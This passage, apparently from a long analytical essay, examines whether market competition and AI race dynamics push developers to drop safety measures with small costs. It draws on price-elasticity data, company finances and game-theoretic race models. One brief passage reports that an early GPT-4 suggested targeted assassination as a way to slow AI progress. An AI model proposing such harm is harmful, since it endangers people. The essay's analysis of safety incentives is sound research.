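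Training on human feedback is the main example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Raters favoured InstructGPT over a much larger GPT-3, and Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers also preferred it to models of similar size without this training. He thinks they probably would have preferred it even if OpenAI had spent much more computing on the other models, which are hard to use because they aren't trained to be helpful.

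Another candidate is Elicit's AI research assistant, which breaks research tasks into small steps that people can inspect. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the answers, so they are paying partly for the ability to check the work. Tools for examining how a model reaches its answers could likewise help developers find ordinary faults as well as dangerous ones.

Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 understates the alignment tax, however. A rival that cared nothing for safety would use the same training rather than sell the original GPT-3, but it would tell the raters to reward only helpfulness. The true alignment tax is the difference between that product and one also trained to refuse dangerous requests, and it could well be positive even though both are far better than GPT-3.

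Harmlessness has some commercial value too. An early version of GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, once suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow AI progress. OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to release it in that state. But a company's reputation depends on the failures people notice, so removing a problem that a model hides well may not bring in any customers.

This is why the methods that sell today may not be the ones that matter for more capable systems. Human feedback works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike expects that models will become able to do tasks people struggle to evaluate, and that developers will then need AI systems to help. Without that help, training could reward answers that only look right. Customers would also struggle to tell the difference, so they would have little reason to pay more for a model whose answers were right.

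People who favour the search for negative taxes don't claim that human feedback solves this problem. They hope to find methods that make a system more capable and safer for the same reason, so that a developer can't take one benefit without the other. For instance, an AI that reasons well about what people want might be a better colleague and less willing to harm them, though it might also be better at manipulating them. The negative taxes found so far show that competition can spread some safety methods, but they are weak evidence about the methods that more capable systems will need.

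### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that a developer with close rivals will usually refuse a very large tax. Their disagreement about small ones comes down to several questions that evidence could help answer:

- **Does the tax stay small as AI systems become more capable?** To find out, researchers would have to compare each safe model with the best commercial model that someone could make without the safety work, over several generations.
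- **Can developers identify the dangerous actions beforehand?** If most serious incidents come from tasks that a developer would have flagged, it can afford expensive protection. If they come from routine work, it probably can't.
- **How easily do customers switch?** The strict claim needs them to leave over a difference of 1% or less. The threshold claim allows many of them to stay.
- **How much does a short delay matter?** A release a few weeks late might lose a market permanently, or only a few weeks of sales.
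- **Does competition remove firms with extra costs?** If firms with higher costs survive for decades in other industries, a small alignment tax may be survivable too.
- **Can the law make every developer pay?** A developer in another country may be out of reach.
- **What have AI developers done when safety cost them something?** The strict claim predicts that they drop even cheap measures once a rival does without them. The threshold claim predicts that they keep the cheap ones and drop the expensive ones.

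## Whether customers would leave over a small difference

In the identical-products example, a developer with a 1% alignment tax loses every customer because buyers choose on price alone. If the products differ, some buyers prefer each one, and a developer with a slightly higher price loses only the customers who were nearly indifferent between them.

### When the products differ

Economists often describe such a market with a *logit* demand curve, which *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses, for example, to simulate AI systems that set prices. With two sellers, and leaving out people who buy from neither, A's share of sales is:

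share of A = e^(−a/μ) / (e^(−a/μ) + e^(−b/μ))

Here *a* and *b* are the two prices, and μ measures how much buyers' tastes vary. Almost everyone buys the cheaper product if μ is close to zero, but price has little effect on which one they choose if μ is large.

Suppose both firms charge 1 and split the market equally, and each has a price elasticity of 5, so that raising its price by 1% loses it about 5% of its sales. That corresponds to a μ of 0.1. If A now charges 1.01, its share becomes:

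1 / (1 + e^(0.01/0.1)) = 1 / (1 + e^0.1) ≈ 47.5%

A has lost a twentieth of its customers. At a price 10% higher, its share would be about 27%, which is a serious loss, but it would still have a business.

A could instead absorb the cost, so that customers see the same product at the same price. If serving customers takes 40% of revenue, a 1% rise in that cost takes another 0.4% of revenue. Gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) falls from 60% of revenue to 59.6%, a drop of about 0.7%.

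These two illustrations don't describe the same firm, though. A firm with an elasticity of 5 and a margin (the share of revenue left as gross profit) of 60% would earn more by cutting its price. To maximise profit, it would set its margin at 1 divided by the elasticity, or 20%. Serving costs would then be 80% of revenue, and absorbing a 1% rise in them would take 4% of gross profit. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

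| Price elasticity | Margin | Market share after a 1% price rise | Market share after a 10% price rise | Gross profit lost by absorbing a 1% cost rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 49.0% | 40.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 20% | 47.5% | 26.9% | 4% |
| 20 | 5% | 40.1% | 1.8% | 19% |
| 100 | 1% | 11.9% | almost 0% | 99% |

A 1% tax is nearly fatal only in the last row, but a 10% tax is already very dangerous at an elasticity of 20.

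### How buyers respond to price

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use hundreds of language models through one interface. Changing models is easier there than almost anywhere else, so if buyers leave over small differences, it should be visible there.

Anyone can download an open model's parameters, and several companies often host the same model. Their services are the nearest thing to identical products in this market. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared these hosts day by day and found that a 1% higher price went with about 1.1% less usage, measured in tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers bill. Users may watch prices less closely than this suggests, because OpenRouter's software considers price when it picks a host for them. Hosts also charged very different prices for the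 same model, which would be hard to sustain if every buyer took the cheapest.

The long-run response is probably larger. A customer that ignores a price change this week may still leave when it next reviews its suppliers. An elasticity of 1.1 would also imply a margin of about 90% for a profit-maximising firm, which seems implausible for a company hosting a model that its rivals can download for free.

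*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, compared different developers' models, grouped into flagship, balanced and value ranges. The average elasticity was 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about market size. Individual models' prices hardly changed during the study, so Lisk had to rely on changes in each group's average price, which also moves when users switch between models within the group. An elasticity below 1 also can't fully describe the demand a firm faces, because the firm would then gain by raising its price.

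OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), gives an even lower figure: usage was only 0.5 to 0.7% higher where prices were 10% lower. But it compares models of different quality, and better models tend to cost more, which hides some of the effect of price. When Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model, their estimated elasticity roughly doubled, from 0.55 to 1.08.

A large price cut in the summer of 2026 provides a more direct test. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, discounts and a cut in OpenAI's list prices together made two new models, Terra and Luna, 60% and 90% cheaper for most of a 19-day promotion. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. If price elasticity was the same at every price, it was about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because both models were less than three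 weeks old, but use of a third model launched the same day without a discount grew by only 11%.

About three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other developers, so customers move between companies when the saving is large. About 32% of the customers who used the two models during the promotion kept using them in the six days after it ended. That isn't good evidence that they would have stayed at the old prices, because OpenAI's list price cuts were still in force.

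With elasticities between 1.1 and 1.9, a 10% higher price would lose a developer roughly 10 to 16% of its usage, and a 1% higher price 1 to 2%. These figures are a long extrapolation from discounts of 60 and 90%. Someone who switches supplier to save 60% may not bother to save 1%, particularly if they would lose something by switching. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions accumulated conversations and personalisation, which don't transfer easily between providers. It also describes how the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the much cheaper DeepSeek, so these obstacles don't protect a developer from a large enough price gap.

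List prices in the summer of 2026 differed by far more than a small alignment tax would add. Forkast reports that a million tokens of output cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $15 from Kimi K3, both Chinese models, and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5. These models differ in quality, but Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same test score, yet closed models kept roughly 60 to 75% of usage for most of 2025.

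But a stable market share doesn't prove that a developer could pass the tax on to its customers. A cheaper rival gives customers a reason to demand a lower price, even if none of them switches. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open models limit closed developers' prices in this way. It also notes that common technical standards are making it easier to switch, although tools built for one provider still need some adapting for another. If software starts choosing the cheapest adequate model for every request, a 1% price difference could matter much more than it does when people choose.

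### How buyers respond to quality

Buyers may mind a 1% loss in performance more than a 1% increase in price. The study of financial markets cites mid-2025 figures showing that closed models cost about eight times as much per token as open ones, although the open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Buyers may have paid the difference for trust, privacy or support. But if they paid it mainly for the extra performance, an alignment tax that lowered performance would remove part of what they were paying for.

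Prices collected by Demirer and colleagues can be used to convert a loss of quality into a rough price difference. Their quality index averages eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. Across models, each extra point went with a price about 3 to 5% higher, depending on what else they controlled for. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the median loss from safety training was 1.7 points. If a loss of that size carried over to this index, it would correspond to a price difference of roughly 5 to 9%. The two studies used different tests, and price differences between models don't measure what any one customer would pay. Still, the estimate suggests that an ordinary performance tax could be closer to Leike's 10% than to 1%.

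Many customers already accept lower quality to save money. In December 2025, about nine tenths of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less, although the best models scored above 70. Programmers used models that scored much closer to the best than translators did, so a small loss on a coding test probably matters more commercially than the same loss in translation.

Customers adopt better models quickly. None of the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February. But customers often move to a newer model from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while leading models from OpenAI and Google lost little. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests that some users stay even with old models because testing a replacement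 is expensive, people build applications around a particular model, and models may differ in ways that tests miss.

Firms outside OpenRouter also tend to settle on one model. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms on Microsoft's cloud service used a single model in a given month, and most of those that tried several sent over 90% of their work to one of them. Such a firm could tolerate a small disadvantage for some time, but it could also move all its business at once when it compared suppliers.

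Consumers often use AI products for free, so a developer could lose them by giving worse answers but not by charging 1% more. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed votes by people who saw two anonymous answers to their own question and chose the better one. They generally preferred models with high test scores, but their tastes in tone, length and formatting varied widely. They also strongly disliked tentative answers. Safety training that made a model hedge in every reply could therefore drive away more users than a slightly lower score in mathematics would.

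Leike's DALL·E 2 example, in which more people adopted less restricted image generators, also concerns quality. It dates from 2022, when the market was new, and it involved refusals. When the system refuses a legitimate request, the customer gets nothing, which is very different from getting a picture that is 1% worse. Stable Diffusion was also free to download and run, so it could have spread faster even with identical restrictions. This supports Leike's caution in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* against reading too much into the comparison.

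### Whether developers have a margin to pay from

A deeper objection to the identical-products example is that developers could not recover their training costs. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of serving each customer, a developer that spent $2 billion training a model earns nothing towards that sum. Its rivals are in the same position, so investors would eventually stop funding new models. The industry can last only if products stay different enough to sell above unit cost, or if enough firms leave for the others to raise their prices. In both cases the surviving firms have margins from which they can pay a small tax.

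Someone who thinks any alignment tax loses can reply that developers already spend their whole margin. If new firms keep entering until gross profit only just covers training, any money a developer spends on safety comes out of its research on the next model. Margins may also be negative, with investors covering the gap.

The two largest specialist developers are in very different positions. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, which shows that revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was only about two thirds of computing costs. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $11.6 billion and computing cost $5.6 billion. Adjusted operating profit for the first half of the year, after other running costs, was 10% of revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 11% for the third quarter.

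Computing costs equal about 48% of revenue, so making all computing 1% more expensive would lower a 10% operating margin to about 9.5%, a minor loss. A 10% increase would lower the margin to about 5%, taking nearly half the profit. The adjusted figures leave out the shares Anthropic gives its employees, which are a real cost to its owners, so the true margin is thinner.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss for the same quarter at more than $10.9 billion. A safety measure that cost 1% of revenue would add $100 million to that loss, an increase of less than 1%. It is hard to argue that competition immediately eliminates any firm with slightly higher costs when one of the leading firms can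 have a quarterly loss larger than its revenue.

Investors accept such losses because they expect large profits later. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates what would justify investors' $965 billion valuation of Anthropic in May 2026. In the main scenario, annual revenue has to reach about $1.47 trillion within ten years, with 25% of it left as cash after all expenses and investment. If computing still took about half of revenue, a 1% tax on computing would reduce that 25% to about 24.5%. The company's value would fall by roughly 2%, or about $20 billion. It could easily survive that, but its shareholders would have a strong financial reason to object.

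Losing customers would hurt more than a small rise in costs. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's commitments to computing suppliers, 70% of which it can't cancel. Peterson notes that many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts. If 5% of revenue disappeared while costs stayed the same, a 10% operating margin would fall by about half. A developer with these commitments would rather absorb the extra cost than risk driving customers away, but it also has good reason to resist a safety measure that customers notice.

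### The tax as a delay

AI prices fall so quickly that a small cost difference can be expressed in days. If the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold each year, then a tax of *T* is equivalent to a delay of:

365 × log₁₀(1 + *T*) days

A developer with a 1% tax offers its customers the price that a rival without the tax offered about 1.6 days earlier, and a 10% tax extends that lag to about 15 days. The lag doesn't grow as prices fall, provided the tax stays the same percentage.

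Estimates of how fast prices have fallen vary. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a much slower decline, with token prices falling roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026.

| Rate of price decline | Delay equal to a 1% tax | Delay equal to a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold in two years | 1.1 days | 10 days |
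| Tenfold a year | 1.6 days | 15 days |
| 600-fold in six years | 3.4 days | 33 days |

Prices also fall in large steps. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced list price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, which it attributed to greater efficiency. Even the smaller cut was twice the size of a 10% tax. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the cuts came three weeks after launch, and that cheaper Chinese models had added to the pressure on OpenAI.

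But the strongest models have been getting more expensive. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Someone who needs the best model can't get it more cheaply by waiting two weeks. For that customer, the relevant delay is the time the developer needs to recover any performance lost to safety work, and falling prices don't show how long that takes.

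## Whether a short delay loses the race

A lag of a few days does a developer little harm if it still has its customers when it catches up, but it could lose everything if the first developer to build a sufficiently advanced AI captures all the gains. A RAND report describes both possibilities. Early leads in AGI may erode as rivals invest and imitate, or AGI may differ enough from earlier technologies for the leader to stay ahead permanently.

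### Trading safety for speed

Many formal models of this race build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model has five parts:

1. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
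4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the teams' *enmity*. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

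*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. More enmity lowers safety by making victory more valuable. More teams lower safety because each is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead, Δ, limits how safe it can be. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or total safety if its lead is big enough.

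The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1, so that total safety costs as much as the whole range of capability:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

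In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, more teams make it less likely that a weak, risk-taking one wins. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses a different model, in which disaster strikes if activity passes an unknown threshold. It similarly finds that, although a second competitor creates the danger, further competitors reduce recklessness.

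The strict claim corresponds to a μ of zero, where all teams are equally capable and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. When μ is above zero and nobody knows any team's capability, teams choose total safety if it means giving up at most 1/(*en*) of the range of capability, which is half the range for two bitter rivals and a fifth for five bitter rivals. If total safety meant giving up only 1% of the range, two bitter rivals with public capabilities would face about a 1% chance of disaster, all of it from races in which the leader was ahead by less than that 1%.

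Developers could also lower enmity by sharing the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge by every team to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the teams pledge half and consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then falls to 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.625. A team leading by 0.5 would raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8.

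### How decisive a small lead is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. In a real race luck also matters. A research idea may fail, or a data centre may open late. Economists often represent this with a contest function. If two developers have performance *x* and *y*, the first wins with probability:

*x*^r / (*x*^r + *y*^r)

The exponent *r* measures how decisive a lead is. At *r* = 0, both developers are equally likely to win, and as *r* grows, the better developer becomes more likely to win.

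Suppose one developer adopts a safety measure that lowers its performance by 1%, and its rival adopts none. At *r* = 1, the first developer's chance of winning is 0.99/1.99, or 49.7%. The last column of the table shows when the measure is worth adopting, assuming that the developer gets nothing if it loses or if there is a disaster, and that it has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster without the measure.

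| *r* | Chance of winning with a 1% handicap | Chance of winning with a 10% handicap | Chance of avoiding disaster that justifies a 1% handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 47.4% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 25.9% | 94.8% |
| 100 | 26.8% | 0.003% | None is high enough |

Even at *r* = 100, a developer with a 1% handicap wins more than a quarter of the time. A developer with a handicap of any size is certain to lose only in the limit as *r* goes to infinity.

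But a low *r* doesn't protect safety by itself. At every *r* above zero, a developer gains a little by trimming its safety work, even if the gain is only a quarter of a percentage point. If a disaster would harm only outsiders, that small gain is reason enough to keep trimming. If the developer would suffer too, it stops when the next cut would hurt it more through added risk than help it in the race, so spending on safety can shrink without vanishing. The same is true if its staff or the law imposes a small penalty for each cut.

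Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a race with *r* = 1. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, where safety means the odds against causing a disaster. A parameter θ, which they treat as the size of the safety tax, sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by 0.5% unless the developer spends more on safety.

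They used the model to ask whether expensive computing makes AI safer. For identical developers, it does only if θ is greater than α/β, where α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to extra computing. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of computing, α and β are both 0.5, and developers who double their spending on both change safety by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). Safety rises by 19% if θ is 0.5 and falls by 16% if θ is 1.5. Cheap computing therefore makes the race more dangerous when the safety tax is large.

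Giving one developer cheaper computing can also backfire. A large enough subsidy makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. But a small subsidy may only make the race closer. For the same reason, Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety. They calculated these results numerically for particular parameters. Their model can't test whether developers would abandon safety completely, because it assumes that a developer that spends nothing on safety is certain to cause a disaster.

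### How long a delay a small tax causes

Suppose that a developer with capability *A* makes progress at a speed *f*(*A*). The function can have any shape, so progress may feed on itself, with better AI speeding up the research that improves it. The time needed to get from the starting level to a target is:

*T* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*)

A constant 1% tax on research speed replaces *f*(*A*) with 0.99*f*(*A*), so the time *T* becomes *T*/0.99. Each stage takes about 1% longer, whether it took a year or an hour. A two-year path grows from 730 days to 737.4, a delay of about a week.

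The gap in capability on a given date depends on how quickly progress accelerates. On day *t*, the taxed developer has reached the level its rival had on day 0.99*t*. If capability doubles every three months, the rival is about 6% ahead after two years. The gap can be far larger if the speed of progress rises with the square of capability, so that doubling capability makes progress four times as fast. An untaxed developer that starts at 1 then has a capability of 1/(1 − *t*/730) on day *t*, which grows without limit as day 730 approaches. No real system could follow this curve to the end, but it shows how a short delay can produce a large gap in capability near the end.

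| Day | Capability without the tax | Capability with a 1% tax | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| 657 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 1.09 |
| 723 | 104 | 51 | 2.0 |
| 729 | 730 | 88 | 8.3 |

On day 729 the untaxed developer is more than eight times as capable as its rival, but the rival will reach the same level about a week later. The delay matters more than the capability gap if a late arrival can still share the prize, such as sales. The gap matters more if the leader can use a brief advantage to stop its rival from ever catching up, for example by sabotaging its computers. Here it would have to do so within about eight days.

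A week's delay changes the winner only if the developers would otherwise have finished within a week of each other. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, and the gap between their finishing dates follows a bell curve. A delay of 7.4 days would reverse the result about 1.6% of the time if the standard deviation of the gap is six months, and 20% of the time if it is two weeks.

The calculation assumes that the tax stays at 1%. The delay grows if the slower developer loses customers or investors and has to cut its research budget, but it shrinks if computing improves with time regardless of what the developer does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models an 18-month path on which a developer's computing doubles every six months. A 1% cut in research speed then delays the finish by 3.4 days instead of 5.5, because the slower developer has more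 computing by the time it reaches each later stage. Progress accelerates along this path, and the second half of the capability range takes the last three months. Even so, the taxed developer is only about 4% of the range behind when the untaxed one finishes.

A time-to-deployment tax can be much larger than the delay in the example. Leike reported three months for OpenAI, which is about twelve times as long. But a developer can sometimes use the model internally before release, so a late release doesn't have to slow its research by the same amount.

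### When rivals can watch and respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once. Real developers can see at least some of what their rivals do and change course, and researchers used two models from 2026 to study how that affects the race.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to advance, from a complete stop to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace below that maximum. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. *Pacing* means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

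The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two thresholds:

lower threshold = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

upper threshold = (1 − *g*)α

Here *g* is the speed of safety as a fraction of the maximum, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Below the lower threshold, two firms that start level with safety can't keep pacing, because either would gain by racing. Between the thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Above the upper threshold, racing forever isn't stable, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

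These thresholds fall as pacing slows firms less. Suppose that α is 50% a year and β is 40%, and that the risk is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety. The thresholds are then a 5% and a 25% risk of disaster per year if pacing means going at half speed, but 0.1% and 0.5% if it means going 1% slower. A 1% tax on speed can therefore persist under competition even if racing would add only a small risk.

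The result is less reassuring if the risk starts at zero and rises as the firms move further ahead of safety. Racing can then remain stable no matter how little pacing would slow the firms, because firms that pull ahead of safety slowly face little danger at first. Fudenberg and Koh also work through a case between the thresholds in which the leader does slightly better by racing immediately (0.3448 per unit of its initial profit) than by pacing until its rival catches up (0.3396). Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone.

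Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals learn of a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, the firm can build a lead before they respond. At intermediate risks, pacing lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. Information helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can punish a rival for speeding up only if they can see it doing so. This result is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model learn how close the race is but cannot respond to what the others choose.

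*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can't start again and that danger comes only from advancing. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of continuing equals the proportional gain in profit from it. In one example that gain is β + γ/2, where β is now the growth in the size of the prize and γ plays the same role as *r* in the contest function. With a β of 0.3, the firms stop by the time the risk reaches 0.3 if leads don't matter (γ = 0), 0.8 if γ is 1 and 5.3 if γ is 10. The firms therefore tolerate more danger when a small lead is more decisive. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, it is also possible that neither firm ever stops, which makes disaster certain.

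Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, where the second to deploy gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would harm both equally, whoever deploys first, so the harm cancels out when a player compares the payoffs from going first and going second. Players therefore deploy even when they expect a negative payoff, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter them.

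Tan and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* differ on whether one developer's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. Tan argues that the rival will deploy anyway, so a developer that holds back gives up the prize without avoiding the risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down reduces the danger for as long as it stays ahead, and its rival may then slow down too. Tan's argument is strongest in the last moments of a race between two developers with equally dangerous systems. It applies less well to a safety measure that makes one developer's own system less likely to cause the catastrophe.

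### How much the prize matters

Gan's model quantifies these incentives. Three developers each choose what share of their computing to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. The survivors compete for a commercial prize, and at the contest's baseline strength, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

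At that strength, a developer 7.4 days behind two evenly matched rivals wins 32.9% of the time instead of 33.3%. A three-month delay lowers its chance to 28.5%. In the model, a developer will accept an extra month of delay if this raises everyone's chance of survival by at least about 2.8% of its current value. For an extra 7.4 days, the required increase is about 0.7%, for example from 25% to 25.2%.

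A short delay therefore need not lose the race, but the race is still very dangerous. The table shows the model's outcomes with and without the race.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
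| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing on research. The threshold for a week's delay also depends on that last choice, and none of these figures is a forecast. The model fixes safety spending at 5% of computing, so developers can race by doing more research but not by dropping a safety measure. The comparison still shows that the pace of the race can depend strongly on the value of a small lead.

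In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between safety and speed. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to cause a disaster. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

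According to the same work, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the chance of disaster when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. Jensen and colleagues found something similar about computing prices. In both models, cheap computing can let firms spend more on safety or intensify the race.

It is less clear whether one developer's restraint spreads to its rivals. UChicago News reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the number of developers and the size of the prize. With two developers, the rival always slows down somewhat. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would keep without winning. With four, it must be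 worth more than eight times that amount. Below those thresholds, rivals speed up. Gan's main example is exactly at the three-developer threshold, so a small slowdown by one developer doesn't change its rivals' speed.

### How people behave in a race

In the models, players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do. They paired participants online, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player chose. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

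The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them. But the more often a winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Neither of the main predictions they had registered in advance held up. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later. Its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the signs of the estimates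 support this one.)

The findings about competition came from exploratory analysis. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Part of this difference may reflect pairs in which both players happened to prefer Unsafe. A second analysis, which accounted for such differences between pairs, estimated that the odds rose by about 33% for players who had just chosen Safe. That result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

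The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which was barely significant (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for each player's first choice, the increase was 27% and not significant. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. Averaged over all situations, being behind did not predict Unsafe choices.

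The experiment also can't show how much competition itself matters, because every participant had a rival. Players who took a risk bore it themselves, whereas the worry about AI is largely about harm to others. Safe players moved a third more slowly than Unsafe ones and earned less in every round, a much larger disadvantage than a 1% tax. Some participants sometimes chose Safe anyway, which under the strict claim no competitor would do. However, they had only points to lose and no investors to answer to.

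## Whether competition drives out firms that carry extra costs

Unlike the players in that experiment, commercial AI developers answer to investors. Even if a developer keeps most of its customers and stays close to the leading developers, rivals with lower costs could slowly outgrow it. The strict claim relies on this process, called selection, to drive out developers that care about more than profit.

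Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether competition drives out less profitable firms. They wanted to know whether they could assume that firms maximise profit, even though many managers don't seem to calculate how to do so.

### The argument from survival

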